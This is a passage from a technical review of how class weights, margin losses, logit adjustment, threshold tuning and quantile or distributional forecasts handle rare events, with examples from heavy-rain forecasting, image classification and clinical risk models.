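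The factors in the table are also averages over all the extra warnings, and the most doubtful warnings need a higher ratio of L to C to be worthwhile. A user whose ratio is only just above the factor would do better with a milder weight. Users also differ in how much they need accurate forecasts of ordinary conditions. A grid operator schedules power from every hour of wind, so an 11 percent larger error just above the median may outweigh a few more correct storm warnings. Ning and colleagues suggest using different losses for different purposes, such as squared error for temperature and balanced or scaling-weighted losses for heatwaves. That avoids a compromise between the two, but the forecasts can then contradict each other in the same month.

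## When class weights stop working: cats and dogs trained for 1,000 epochs

In the rain, wind and ocean studies, giving rare outcomes a larger weight usually made a network forecast them more often. This effect can disappear with long training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained image classifiers for far longer than usual and found that even class weights of 256 to 1 eventually made almost no difference.

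The experiment used CIFAR-10's 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog training images to train a network to tell the two apart. The network had five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. One version weighted both classes equally. Sixteen others divided the weight of one class by a power of two from 2 to 256, so the ratio of the two weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. Each version was trained for 1,000 epochs from nine random starts.

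Early in training the weights worked as expected, and a network with a heavy weight on dogs labelled more test images "dog". This effect then faded, and by 1,000 epochs the share of images labelled "dog" no longer followed the weights. All the networks had a test accuracy between 80 and 85 percent by then. The effect took longest to fade for the most extreme weights, and it began to fade long after the networks had classified every training image correctly.

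The networks also tended to give the same label to the same image. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on a test image, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random start. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting and the second uses single networks. Voting removes much of the random variation, so the weights could still have had some effect despite the higher agreement. The share of "dog" labels is better evidence that the effect had mostly gone.

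### Other data and unequal classes

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of class weights also faded with cars and trucks, and with Adam in place of plain gradient descent. They saw it again with BERT, a pretrained language model, trained to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. With extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Researchers usually adapt BERT to a new task in three or four epochs, so they would stop before the effect faded.

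The runs with unequal classes are closest to the rare-event problem. Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the cat images or some of the dog images, then reduced the weight of the larger class by the same factor, which is the standard inverse-frequency correction. With or without the weights, the networks still assigned too many test images to the class with more training images. Because discarding images clearly changed the predictions and reweighting the remaining ones did not, Byrd and Lipton suggest subsampling the common class as an alternative when there is plenty of data.

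In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) replicated the experiment using the same network design, with weights from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230 of 500, every version classified half of the cat and dog test images as dogs, which is the true share. Weights also failed to correct imbalances of up to 16 to 1.

### Penalties and normalisation

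With L2 regularisation, or weight decay, which penalises large parameters in the network, the class weights still had some influence on the predictions after 1,000 epochs. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not preserve this influence, although both methods are commonly used to reduce overfitting.

The class weights also kept some effect on a residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers. That effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, but they could not say why. Although batch normalisation limits the size of those values, the final layer still grew large.

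L2 regularisation is an awkward remedy because it makes the effect of a class weight depend on the size of the penalty. An engineer who sets a weight of 30 on heavy rain has a particular trade-off between misses and false alarms in mind, and changing the penalty would alter it even if the weight stayed at 30. The remedy may also be unreliable. In Vo's replication, L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect when the classes were equal in size, but none when they were unequal, as they are when one class is rare. Vo suspects that the different numbers of training images contributed, but didn't test this.

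### Why the weights drop out

Class weights settle a trade-off between errors on different classes. Vo's experiments show this with artificial data in which each class forms one of two interlocking crescents of points. A straight line can't separate the crescents, so a linear classifier has to misclassify some points, and the weights determined which ones. A small neural network can bend its boundary between the crescents, and its final boundary was the same whatever the weights, because multiplying a training error of zero by a weight still gives zero.

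Many boundaries separate the training points perfectly, and cross-entropy selects one of them. The loss never quite reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training point correctly can still lower it by scaling up all its scores. As the scores grow, the points closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens to the weights. Put a cat at position 0, a dog at position 1 and the boundary at b. The network's score for "dog" at position x is s(x − b), where s sets how steeply the score rises. For points on the correct side, cross-entropy is close to the exponential of minus the score's size, so the weighted loss is about

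w(cat) e^(−sb) + w(dog) e^(−s(1 − b)).

Setting its slope with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1/2 − ln(w(dog)/w(cat)) / (2s).

| Steepness s | Boundary, equal weights | Boundary, dog weight 256 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.497 |

The weight affects the boundary only through its logarithm, which is divided by the growing steepness s. The boundary therefore moves to the midpoint, which is the maximum-margin boundary, as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Its position depends on where the points lie, not on their weights. In the same example, L2 regularisation would stop s from growing, perhaps at 10, and leave the boundary at 0.22. Dropout does not limit the scores in this way.

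Repeating rare samples acts like a weight, so its benefit should fade too. Subsampling, however, removes points, and the nearest remaining ones may be further from the boundary. Missing points probably also explain why a shortage of dogs still harms a network after the weights stop mattering. A small sample of dogs seldom includes the ones that look most like cats, so the boundary ends up too far toward the dogs, and reweighting the existing images can't supply the missing ones.

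### How fast the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton based their argument on earlier proofs for linear networks trained without loss weights. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyzed training with weights. They proved that for a linear model on separable data, which the model can classify perfectly, the gap between the current boundary and the maximum-margin one is at most a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of training steps. The weights change only the constant. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, which fits how slowly the weights' effect faded in the cat and dog runs.

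Weights therefore affect the speed of training, and Xu and colleagues find that larger weights on points near the boundary speed it up. For neural networks they prove a weaker result, that the margin approaches its maximum for any bounded weights as the penalty on the parameters approaches zero.

When a linear model can't separate the data, class weights still affect the result, however long training lasts. Xu and colleagues split such data into a separable part and a remainder. On the remainder, training converges to a solution that the weights determine.

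Stopping early is the simplest way to keep the effect of class weights, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis' four-digit experiment showed its benefit, since their weighted network learned the rare digits much sooner. But the strength of a class weight then depends on the stopping epoch, which people usually choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton ask whether there is a principled way to choose it and leave the question open. Long training without weights may sometimes reach a similar result. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, argue that weights bring the training loss closer to the error that matters on new data, but that an unweighted network can sometimes compensate by driving its loss low enough.

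### Losses that move the margin

If training ends at a maximum-margin boundary, one solution is to change how the margin is defined. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) use a bound on each class's error on new data, which shrinks as the margin or the square root of the number of samples grows. With two classes, moving the boundary widens one class's margin by as much as it narrows the other's. The best split makes each margin proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training samples in the class. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the rare class's margin should be about 3.2 times as wide as the common class's.

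The label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM) loss builds this into cross-entropy. If z(c) is the network's score for class c and y is the correct class, the loss is

−ln [ e^(z(y) − m(y)) / (e^(z(y) − m(y)) + Σ e^(z(j))) ], with m(y) = C / n(y)^(1/4),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and C is a constant to tune. The correct class has to win by an extra m(y), which is larger for rare classes.

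Cao and colleagues combine this with deferred reweighting, which trains the network with equal weights until the last drop in the learning rate, then gives the rare classes inverse-frequency weights. They found that equal weights produce better internal representations in the first stage, while weighting from the start can do damage. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, a milder version of inverse-frequency weighting raised the average error from 61.7 to 66.0 percent.

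They also tested the method on film reviews, after removing 90 percent of the negative ones from the training data.

| Training method | Error on positive reviews (common) | Error on negative reviews (rare) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 2.9% | 70.8% | 36.8% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 5.2% | 42.1% | 23.7% |
| LDAM and deferred reweighting | 4.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Ordinary weights helped a great deal here. Cao and colleagues' substantial L2 regularisation would explain why, given Byrd and Lipton's results. LDAM with deferred reweighting did better than ordinary weights on both classes.

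#### Adding and multiplying

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, examined which changes to the loss survive long training. Their vector-scaling loss includes three kinds:

−w(y) ln [ e^(Δ(y) z(y) + ι(y)) / Σ e^(Δ(c) z(c) + ι(c)) ].

Here w is the ordinary class weight, ι is an amount added to each class's score, and Δ is a factor that multiplies it. The sum runs over all classes. They proved that for linear models on separable data, w and ι have no effect on the final boundary, but Δ does.

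The example of a cat and a dog on a line shows why. A constant added to a score acts like the logarithm of a weight, so it shifts the boundary less and less as the scores grow. A factor that multiplies the score keeps its effect because the change it makes grows with the score. If the dog's factor is 1/3 and the cat's is 1, the boundary settles at 0.25 instead of 0.50, however steep the scores become, and the dog gets three times the cat's margin. The rare class needs the smaller factor because its raw score must then be larger to reach the same loss.

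LDAM probably keeps its margin because Cao and colleagues rescale the final layer's inputs and output vectors to length 1, which prevents the scores from growing without limit. Without that rescaling, the margin should fade too, since LDAM subtracts a constant.

The factors have a drawback at the start of training. When all scores are near zero, a factor of 1/3 acts like a class weight of 1/3, so it slows learning of the class it should help. The added terms counteract this, which is why Kini and colleagues use both. On a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1, the combined loss and the added terms alone both had an average accuracy of 80.8 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for ordinary class weights. On CIFAR-100, the combined loss reached 43.5 percent and the added terms alone reached 42.9 percent. Kini and colleagues tuned the settings on the same images they used for the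 final scores, which somewhat inflates the results of all the tuned methods.

#### Results in 2026

Researchers still use the same imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, in which the largest class has 500 training images and the smallest has 5. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) lists results for the ordinary loss and for the vector-scaling loss combined with SAM, a training method that looks for solutions where small parameter changes barely increase the loss. *CLEAR* (2026) includes logit adjustment, which shifts each class's score according to the logarithm of its frequency.

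| Method | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 64.6% | 36.9% | 11.9% | 38.5% |
| Vector scaling with SAM | 56.4% | 48.8% | 31.7% | 46.6% |
| Logit adjustment | 65.3% | 51.7% | 31.9% | 50.5% |

Vector scaling raised accuracy on the rare classes by 20 points and lowered it on the common ones by 8. Logit adjustment seems not to lower accuracy on the common classes, but its score comes from a different paper with its own training recipe, which affects accuracy a great deal. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning*, a 2026 paper, reports an overall accuracy of 43.9 percent for logit adjustment on the same benchmark.

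The ordinary loss varies just as much. *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* (2026) lists 47.4 percent for it with weight decay and 42.0 percent for LDAM with deferred reweighting, so a good choice of weight decay can help more than a margin loss does. Newer margin-type losses have improved too, and *Beyond Static Costs* (2026) reports 48.9 percent for its own. Class weights can still help when added to another method. On ImageNet-LT, a larger imbalanced collection, adding the weights from the class-confidence paper raised logit adjustment from 51.1 to 52.8 percent.

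As in the earlier image experiments, these balanced scores leave out the cost in false alarms.

### Retraining only the last layer

Class weights do work when most of the network is frozen. In last-layer retraining, engineers train the network as usual, then freeze everything except the final layer and retrain that layer on new examples. The final layer has few adjustable values, so it often can't fit all the new examples perfectly. It then has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other, and the weights influence that trade-off.

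Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for this case, defining it as the one with the lowest error on whichever class does worse. They assumed two bell-shaped clouds of points and a squared-error loss. If π is the rare class's share of the data, r the ratio of common to rare samples and δ the number of dimensions entering the last layer divided by the number of retraining samples, the best weight on the rare class is

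r + (r − 1) δ / (2π − δ).

With unlimited data, δ is 0 and the best weight is the class ratio r. With less data, the best weight is larger than r. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the samples and there are five samples for each dimension, the class ratio is 4 but the best weight is 7. When δ reaches 2π, no weight can equalise the two errors. Heavy rain makes up 1.19 percent of KoMet, so keeping δ below 2π would take more than 42 retraining samples for each dimension.

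Real networks use few of their dimensions, which makes the condition easier to meet. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image network to separate trucks from planes, where planes were 9 percent of the data. Two dimensions held 99 percent of the variation. With 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of about 21.5, compared with a class ratio of 10.1, and the larger weight produced a more balanced classifier. Twenty images include only one or two planes, so the results varied a lot. In their theory, weighting has a lower error than subsampling, especially when data are scarce, because subsampling discards information.

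### Why the forecasters kept the effect

Class weights and intensity weights worked in the weather studies, but none of those studies tested why the effect lasted. The explanation here, inferred from the image experiments and the proofs, is that the forecasters stopped training early and could not fit their training data perfectly.

The evidence for early stopping is fairly direct in some cases. Kim and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and kept the version that did best on held-out data, and Scheepens and colleagues set aside eight years of wind data for early stopping. Epochs of different datasets aren't equivalent, but the number of training steps also differs. Byrd and Lipton's networks made 625,000 updates each, while Tang and colleagues' Korean networks could have made at most 246,000 in 50 epochs, even with one sample per update.

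The second part relies on the uncertainty of weather. When similar conditions lead to different amounts of rain, a network has to compromise, and the weights determine how, as they do on the inseparable part of the data in Xu and colleagues' proof. For rain amounts, weighted squared error leads to a weighted mean only if the network gives one answer to several different outcomes. If it could reproduce every training amount exactly, the weighted and unweighted losses would both be zero and the weights would again have no effect.

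Noise alone doesn't guarantee that the weights keep their effect, however. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the cat and dog labels, which makes the true classes inseparable, but the weights still had little effect by the end of training because the network memorised the wrong labels. The effect of the weights depends on whether the network fits its training data, however noisy they are. KoMet should be harder to memorise because its training samples contain about 2.4 million gauge readings, though many of them describe the same hours and the same few storms. The unweighted German network had already shown signs of memorising, so a larger forecaster trained for longer might lose the effect of its weights.

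The chest X-ray networks fit the explanation well. Their outputs matched the class-weight formula almost exactly, which would be very unlikely if they had memorised their training images.

Researchers could test this directly by training the same rain network with and without class weights, far past the usual stopping point, and saving both versions at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, they would record the errors on heavy rain in the training data and the frequency bias on held-out data. If the inference is right, the weighted network should forecast heavy rain more often than the unweighted one until the training errors disappear, after which the gap should close. Repeating the test on a single month of data, which a network could easily memorise, would show whether fitting the training data is responsible. Both runs should leave out weight decay and batch normalisation at first, since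 either could preserve the effect of the weights for a different reason.

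## Estimating probabilities first and setting the warning threshold afterwards

A class weight inflates the predicted probability of the rare class, and its effect can fade if the network trains long enough to fit its training data exactly. The main alternative to reweighting is to train the network with equal weights, so that it estimates the true chance of heavy rain, and then issue a warning whenever the estimate exceeds a low threshold, such as 10 percent.

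### The same forecasts by another route

For an ideally trained network, the two methods are equivalent. In the earlier example, true chances of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08 and class weights of 1, 5 and 30 gave outputs of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. Dividing each output by its weight and rescaling the results so they add up to 1 recovers the true chances.

| Class | Weighted output | Weight | Output divided by weight | Rescaled |
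|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.130 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.60 |
| Rain | 0.348 | 5 | 0.070 | 0.32 |
| Heavy rain | 0.522 | 30 | 0.017 | 0.08 |

The calculation also works in reverse. Multiplying an unweighted network's probabilities by 1, 5 and 30 and picking the largest product gives the weighted network's forecast. A user who prefers a weight of 10 on heavy rain can apply it to the same probabilities, which here changes the forecast to ordinary rain. With weighted training, each choice of weights needs its own network or a correction like the one in the table.

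In real networks, weighting the loss and correcting the outputs afterwards can give different results for several reasons. Weights speed up learning of the rare class, which matters if training stops early. If a network can't represent the true probabilities everywhere, the weights also influence where it is inaccurate. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, expect no difference between correcting the loss and correcting the outputs when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the two methods may end in different ones.

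### Ovarian tumours

Medical statisticians have tested the two routes most directly, because doctors need risk estimates as well as yes-or-no classifications. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20 percent of them. The researchers used logistic regression models to estimate the risk of cancer from age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour. They trained the models on data from 2,695 of the women and tested them on data from the other 674.

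One set of models used the original data. The others used training data with equal numbers of malignant and benign cases, made by discarding benign cases, repeating malignant ones or applying SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between similar real ones. The study didn't test loss weights, but repeating malignant cases has the same effect on the average loss as giving them more weight.

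None of the corrections made the models better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a malignant tumour gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient with a benign one. Every model had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

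The corrections made the risk estimates much too high. The calibration intercept measures the average error in the log odds, where 0 is ideal and a negative value means the estimated risks are too high. It was about 0.05 for the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after correction. Balancing the classes multiplied the odds of cancer in the training data by 2,177/518, or 4.2, so the class-weight formula predicts an intercept of about −1.44. A patient whose true risk was 19 percent would therefore get an estimate of about 50 percent.

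At the default threshold of 50 percent, the uncorrected model detected only 31 percent of the cancers and classified 96 percent of the benign tumours correctly. Lowering its threshold to 19.2 percent, the share of cancers in the training data, gave much the same result as correcting the data. Either way, the models detected 69 to 75 percent of the cancers and classified 74 to 78 percent of the benign tumours correctly. Among the 674 test patients, they detected roughly 55 to 60 more cancers and raised roughly 100 to 120 more false alarms than the uncorrected model did at the default threshold.

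The difference between the methods matters when a doctor chooses another threshold. With a corrected model, a doctor who wants to refer patients with a risk of 30 percent or more would refer patients whose true risk is as low as about 9 percent. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues counted each correct referral as a benefit and each false alarm as a harm, with the weight of the harm set by the threshold. At thresholds of 30 percent or higher, the corrected models did worse than referring nobody.

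They also simulated events as rare as 1 percent. At the default threshold, the uncorrected models typically detected none of the events, the same collapse seen in the rain networks. Lowering the threshold again worked about as well as correcting the data, and the typical AUC of the uncorrected models was never lower than that of the corrected ones. Shifting all the corrected risks by one constant removed most of the average error. But the shift only removes error that the correction introduced, so correcting and then shifting is worthwhile only if the correction improved the ranking of patients.

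The simulations somewhat favour the uncorrected models, because the outcomes came from a logistic formula that a logistic regression can match exactly. A neural network trained on weather maps is not guaranteed to match the true relationship between its inputs and the outcomes.

### Later tests with other models

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using models that include neural networks and decision trees. In some cases the original developers retrained their own models, changing only the balance of the training data. On average, balancing lowered AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4 percent of participants had, repeating the rare cases left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier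 score from 0.027 to 0.162.

The dataset with the rarest outcome, low blood sugar in intensive care (1.85 percent of readings), was an exception. Discarding common cases raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also made its Brier score much higher. The forest trained on the original data was also badly calibrated, with probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Training without corrections therefore doesn't guarantee usable probabilities, so they need checking on held-out data.

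Andersen and colleagues also summarise a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and colleagues, which found that models trained without corrections were always at least as well calibrated as corrected ones, and that recalibration couldn't fully repair the corrected models. This is a worse result than for logistic regression, perhaps because the distortion in flexible models' risk estimates is more than a constant shift. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that in tree-based models the calibration damage grows steadily with the amount of oversampling, so milder corrections should do less harm. Researchers often don't check for this damage, and none of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) measured calibration.

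The most useful test for neural networks is *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026), which covers 45 two-class tasks. Musayev chose each threshold on held-out data and scored it on separate test data. The score, F1, equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), so it ranks forecasters in the same order as CSI. The table shows the gain in F1 over the same type of model with a 50 percent threshold.

| Model | Threshold tuned | SMOTE and threshold tuned |
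|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

For the first three models, adding artificial cases was worse than tuning the threshold alone. Adding inverse-frequency class weights was also worse, with an average gain of 0.055 compared with 0.067 for tuning alone. The neural network gained almost five times as much from SMOTE and tuning together as from tuning alone, so a high threshold was only a small part of its problem. It probably hadn't learned the rare class well from the original data, possibly because Musayev used early stopping. Thirty of the 45 tasks use synthetic data, so the gains may differ in size on real problems.

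### Logit adjustment

With several classes, one warning threshold isn't enough, and Menon and colleagues proposed a general version. A logit is the score a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. If z(c) is the score for class c and π(c) is that class's share of the training data, post-hoc logit adjustment forecasts the class with the largest value of

z(c) − τ ln π(c).

The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare classes. The constant τ sets the strength of this adjustment. With τ = 1, the rule amounts to dividing each probability by the class's share. Using KoMet's shares, the probabilities 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08 become 0.69, 2.77 and 6.72, so the forecast is heavy rain.

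Menon and colleagues derive this rule from the balanced error, which averages the classes' error rates so that each class counts equally. Few weather services would want that weighting for heavy rain. For a yes-or-no forecast, τ = 1 gives the same warning threshold as inverse-frequency weights (1.2 percent for KoMet's heavy rain), and τ = 0.5 gives the same threshold as inverse-square-root weights (about 10 percent). A forecaster who cares about CSI can choose the τ with the highest CSI on held-out data.

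The adjustment assumes that the network's probabilities are reasonable. An overconfident network has very large gaps between its scores, so subtracting a constant rarely changes which score is largest. Menon and colleagues suggest either calibrating such a network first, for example by dividing all its scores by a number chosen on held-out data, or tuning τ, which has a similar effect.

They also put the adjustment into the loss:

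−ln [ e^(z(y) + τ ln π(y)) / Σ e^(z(c) + τ ln π(c)) ],

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over all classes. The added terms favour common classes during training, so the network has to give rare classes higher scores to compensate. Leaving the terms out afterwards gives the adjusted forecast. With τ = 1, keeping them gives estimates of the true probabilities, so this loss doesn't force a choice between the two.

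Inverse-frequency weights and this loss have the same ideal solution, but they can produce different networks. Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared six losses for identifying cell types from gene activity, using three pretrained models and three datasets. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5 percent of the training data. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all cell types.

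| Loss | Multiple sclerosis: macro-F1 | Rare recall | Zheng68K: macro-F1 | Rare recall | Pancreas: macro-F1 | Rare recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.656 | 0.596 | 0.711 | 0.610 | 0.794 | 0.710 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.721 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.634 | 0.816 | 0.772 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 0.650 | 0.632 | 0.704 | 0.685 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

Logit adjustment raised recall on rare types in every dataset but never raised macro-F1, because it produced more false identifications than any other loss. Dong and Zhong conclude that it mainly moved the threshold, which balanced error rewards but macro-F1 penalises. They used default settings for every loss, so a smaller τ might have done better. The class weights did slightly better than plain cross-entropy even on a score that doesn't depend on a threshold (0.728 against 0.712), but the difference is small compared with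 the variation between runs and models.

### Forecasting quantiles of rain

A network that forecasts rain amounts has no class probabilities to adjust, but it can forecast quantiles. The 90 percent quantile is the amount that the rain has a 90 percent chance of staying below. *Beyond MSE*, a 2026 study by van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon, trains a network to output the 50, 90 and 95 percent quantiles using the pinball loss. For an observed amount y, a forecast f and a quantile level q, the loss is

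q (y − f) if y ≥ f, and (1 − q)(f − y) if y < f.

At q = 0.9, forecasting 1 mm too little adds nine times as much loss as forecasting 1 mm too much. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by q per mm when the rain exceeds it and increases the loss by 1 − q per mm when it doesn't. These changes balance on average when the chance of exceeding the forecast is 1 − q, so the q quantile minimizes the expected loss.

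A quantile forecast therefore has a built-in warning threshold. The 90 percent quantile is above 10 mm/h wherever the chance of more than 10 mm/h is above 10 percent, while the median is above 10 mm/h only where that chance is above 50 percent. The three outputs act as warnings with probability thresholds of 50, 10 and 5 percent, without inflating any probabilities.

Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon used Dutch radar maps to forecast rain up to an hour ahead. They kept only cases with rain over at least half the map. The frequency bias in the table is approximate because it is calculated from POD and FAR values averaged over lead times.

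| Event | Forecast | CSI | POD | FAR | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm/h or more | Network trained on squared error | 0.594 | 0.837 | 0.330 | 1.25 |
| | Median | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.223 | 1.02 |
| | 90% quantile | 0.552 | 0.970 | 0.439 | 1.73 |
| | 95% quantile | 0.503 | 0.985 | 0.493 | 1.94 |
| 10 mm/h or more | Network trained on squared error | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.756 | 0.30 |
| | Median | 0.117 | 0.144 | 0.646 | 0.41 |
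| | 90% quantile | 0.174 | 0.456 | 0.788 | 2.15 |
| | 95% quantile | 0.153 | 0.563 | 0.831 | 3.33 |

For heavy rain, the 90 percent quantile had nearly three times the CSI of the network trained on squared error. Compared with the median, it had about 310 more hits and 1,430 more false alarms per 1,000 events, or 4.6 more false alarms for each extra hit. The ranking was the same at 20 mm/h, where the CSI was 0.107 for the 90 percent quantile, 0.060 for the median and 0.039 for squared error. The upper quantiles did worse on light rain, but this matters little to the user because the same network provides the median for ordinary forecasts.

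The predicted median also had an 8.6 percent lower squared error than the network trained to minimise squared error. This wouldn't happen with ideal training, because the mean has the lowest squared error. Learning the upper quantiles probably helped train the shared layers, as a second task can. The comparison uses the best of five runs for each loss, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

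The predicted probabilities used to compute the median were still too high for heavy rain. When the median reaches 10 mm/h, the chance of that much rain should be at least 50 percent, but rain reached 10 mm/h in only about 35 percent of those cases. When the median reached 20 mm/h, rain did so in only 20 percent of cases.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

The next step is to forecast the probability of every possible amount. Baggio and Muzy, in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), compared this with the usual yes-or-no classifier for strong wind and intense hourly rain in southeastern France. Both methods forecast one to six hours ahead using the same network design, which combines station readings with two physics models. The classifier needed a separate network for each threshold. The other network output three numbers that describe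 a full probability distribution, which gives the chance of passing any threshold.

A classifier for a rare event learns only from whether each hour passed the threshold, so a wind just below it gets the same label as a calm day. A network that forecasts the distribution of wind speeds learns from every hour how the weather shifts the wind up or down. In a simplified model with bell-shaped noise, Baggio and Muzy show that the distribution forecast's squared error in the event probability, divided by the classifier's, shrinks roughly in proportion to the event's frequency.

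The table gives their results six hours ahead. The log score is the average cross-entropy, so lower is better.

| Event | AUC, classifier | AUC, distribution | Log score, classifier | Log score, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 5% of hours | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Wind, 0.5% of hours | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Rain, about 4% of hours | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
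| Rain, about 0.4% of hours | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The gap was small for the more common events and large for the rarest rain. Always forecasting a chance of 0.4 percent would give a log score of about 0.026, so the rain classifier probably did worse than that constant forecast. The distribution also had better CSI and HSS for every event, with the best threshold for each score. These scores include the validation data used for early stopping, but that should affect both methods about equally.

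For rain, Baggio and Muzy tried three families of distribution that each allow for dry hours, and got similar results. They conclude that most extremes come from predictable shifts of the whole distribution. The method should work less well for storms that develop in ways that can't be inferred from ordinary rain.

It also can't be trusted far beyond the heaviest rain in the training data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that AI weather models generalise less well than physics models to record-breaking events. Extreme value theory offers a partial remedy. Above a high level u, the tails of most common distributions have nearly the same form:

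P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ (x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ the heaviness of the tail. If u = 10 mm, σ = 8 mm and γ = 0.1, about 11 percent of heavy-rain hours would exceed 30 mm. The data above u determine both constants, so moderately heavy rain provides information about extreme rain. If u is too low the formula doesn't hold, and if it is too high there are too few cases to estimate the constants.

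### Choosing the threshold for very rare events

With calibrated probabilities, the best warning threshold depends on the score being maximized. For CSI, the threshold is C/(1 + C), where C is the best achievable CSI. If C is 0.05, the threshold is just below 5 percent, and it is never above 50 percent for any C.

Simulations by Nikolopoulos seem to contradict this. As the event became rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the best threshold for F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99. The best threshold for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which many researchers recommend for imbalanced data, changed almost identically. Nikolopoulos kept the model's scores fixed while reducing the number of events, so a score of 0.9 corresponded to an ever smaller true chance and the threshold had to rise. A threshold tuned at one event frequency is therefore wrong at another unless the probabilities are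 recalibrated.

Nikolopoulos proposes a score whose best threshold doesn't drift towards 0 or 1:

POD / (α F + 1 − α),

where F is the share of non-events that got a warning and α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much false alarms matter. On credit data, it led to cut-offs between 4 and 9 percent for the probability of default. But a stable threshold isn't necessarily a sensible one. With α = 0.5, the selective forecaster from the beginning, with 60 hits and 240 false alarms, scores 0.98, while warning everywhere scores 1. The score makes sense only if misses become more costly as events become rarer, or with a larger α.

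Tuning any threshold on held-out data also gets harder as events get rarer. In Musayev's tests, the average gain from tuning peaked at 0.120 for imbalances between 1:15 and 1:40 and fell to 0.045 beyond 1:100, probably because the held-out data contained too few events to locate the best threshold. KoMet's heavy rain, at about 1:83, is close to 1:100. A user who knows the costs can avoid tuning by warning whenever the event's probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss avoided. This still requires calibrated probabilities, and checking calibration for rare events also requires enough of those events.

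### When the probabilities contain no signal

Moving the threshold doesn't change how a network ranks cases, so it can't help a network that gives every point the same chance of heavy rain. Logit adjustment after training has the same limit because, as *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) notes, it leaves the network's internal representation unchanged.

For some networks, a lower threshold can fix only part of the problem. Dong and Zhong found four rare cell types for which none of the six losses reached an average F1 of 0.2. In Korea, MetNet predicted high probabilities of heavy rain in the wrong places, which a lower threshold can't fix. The German rain network with a heavy-rain CSI of 0 is harder to judge. Tang and colleagues' ablation doesn't include that network with a lower threshold, so some of the gain they credit to class weights might have been possible without retraining.

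Measuring the AUC for heavy rain with and without weights would help show whether the weights did more than move the threshold. If the AUC is the same, the unweighted network with a lower threshold would do as well, and the weights would not distort its probabilities. If the AUC is higher with weights, they also improved what the network learned.
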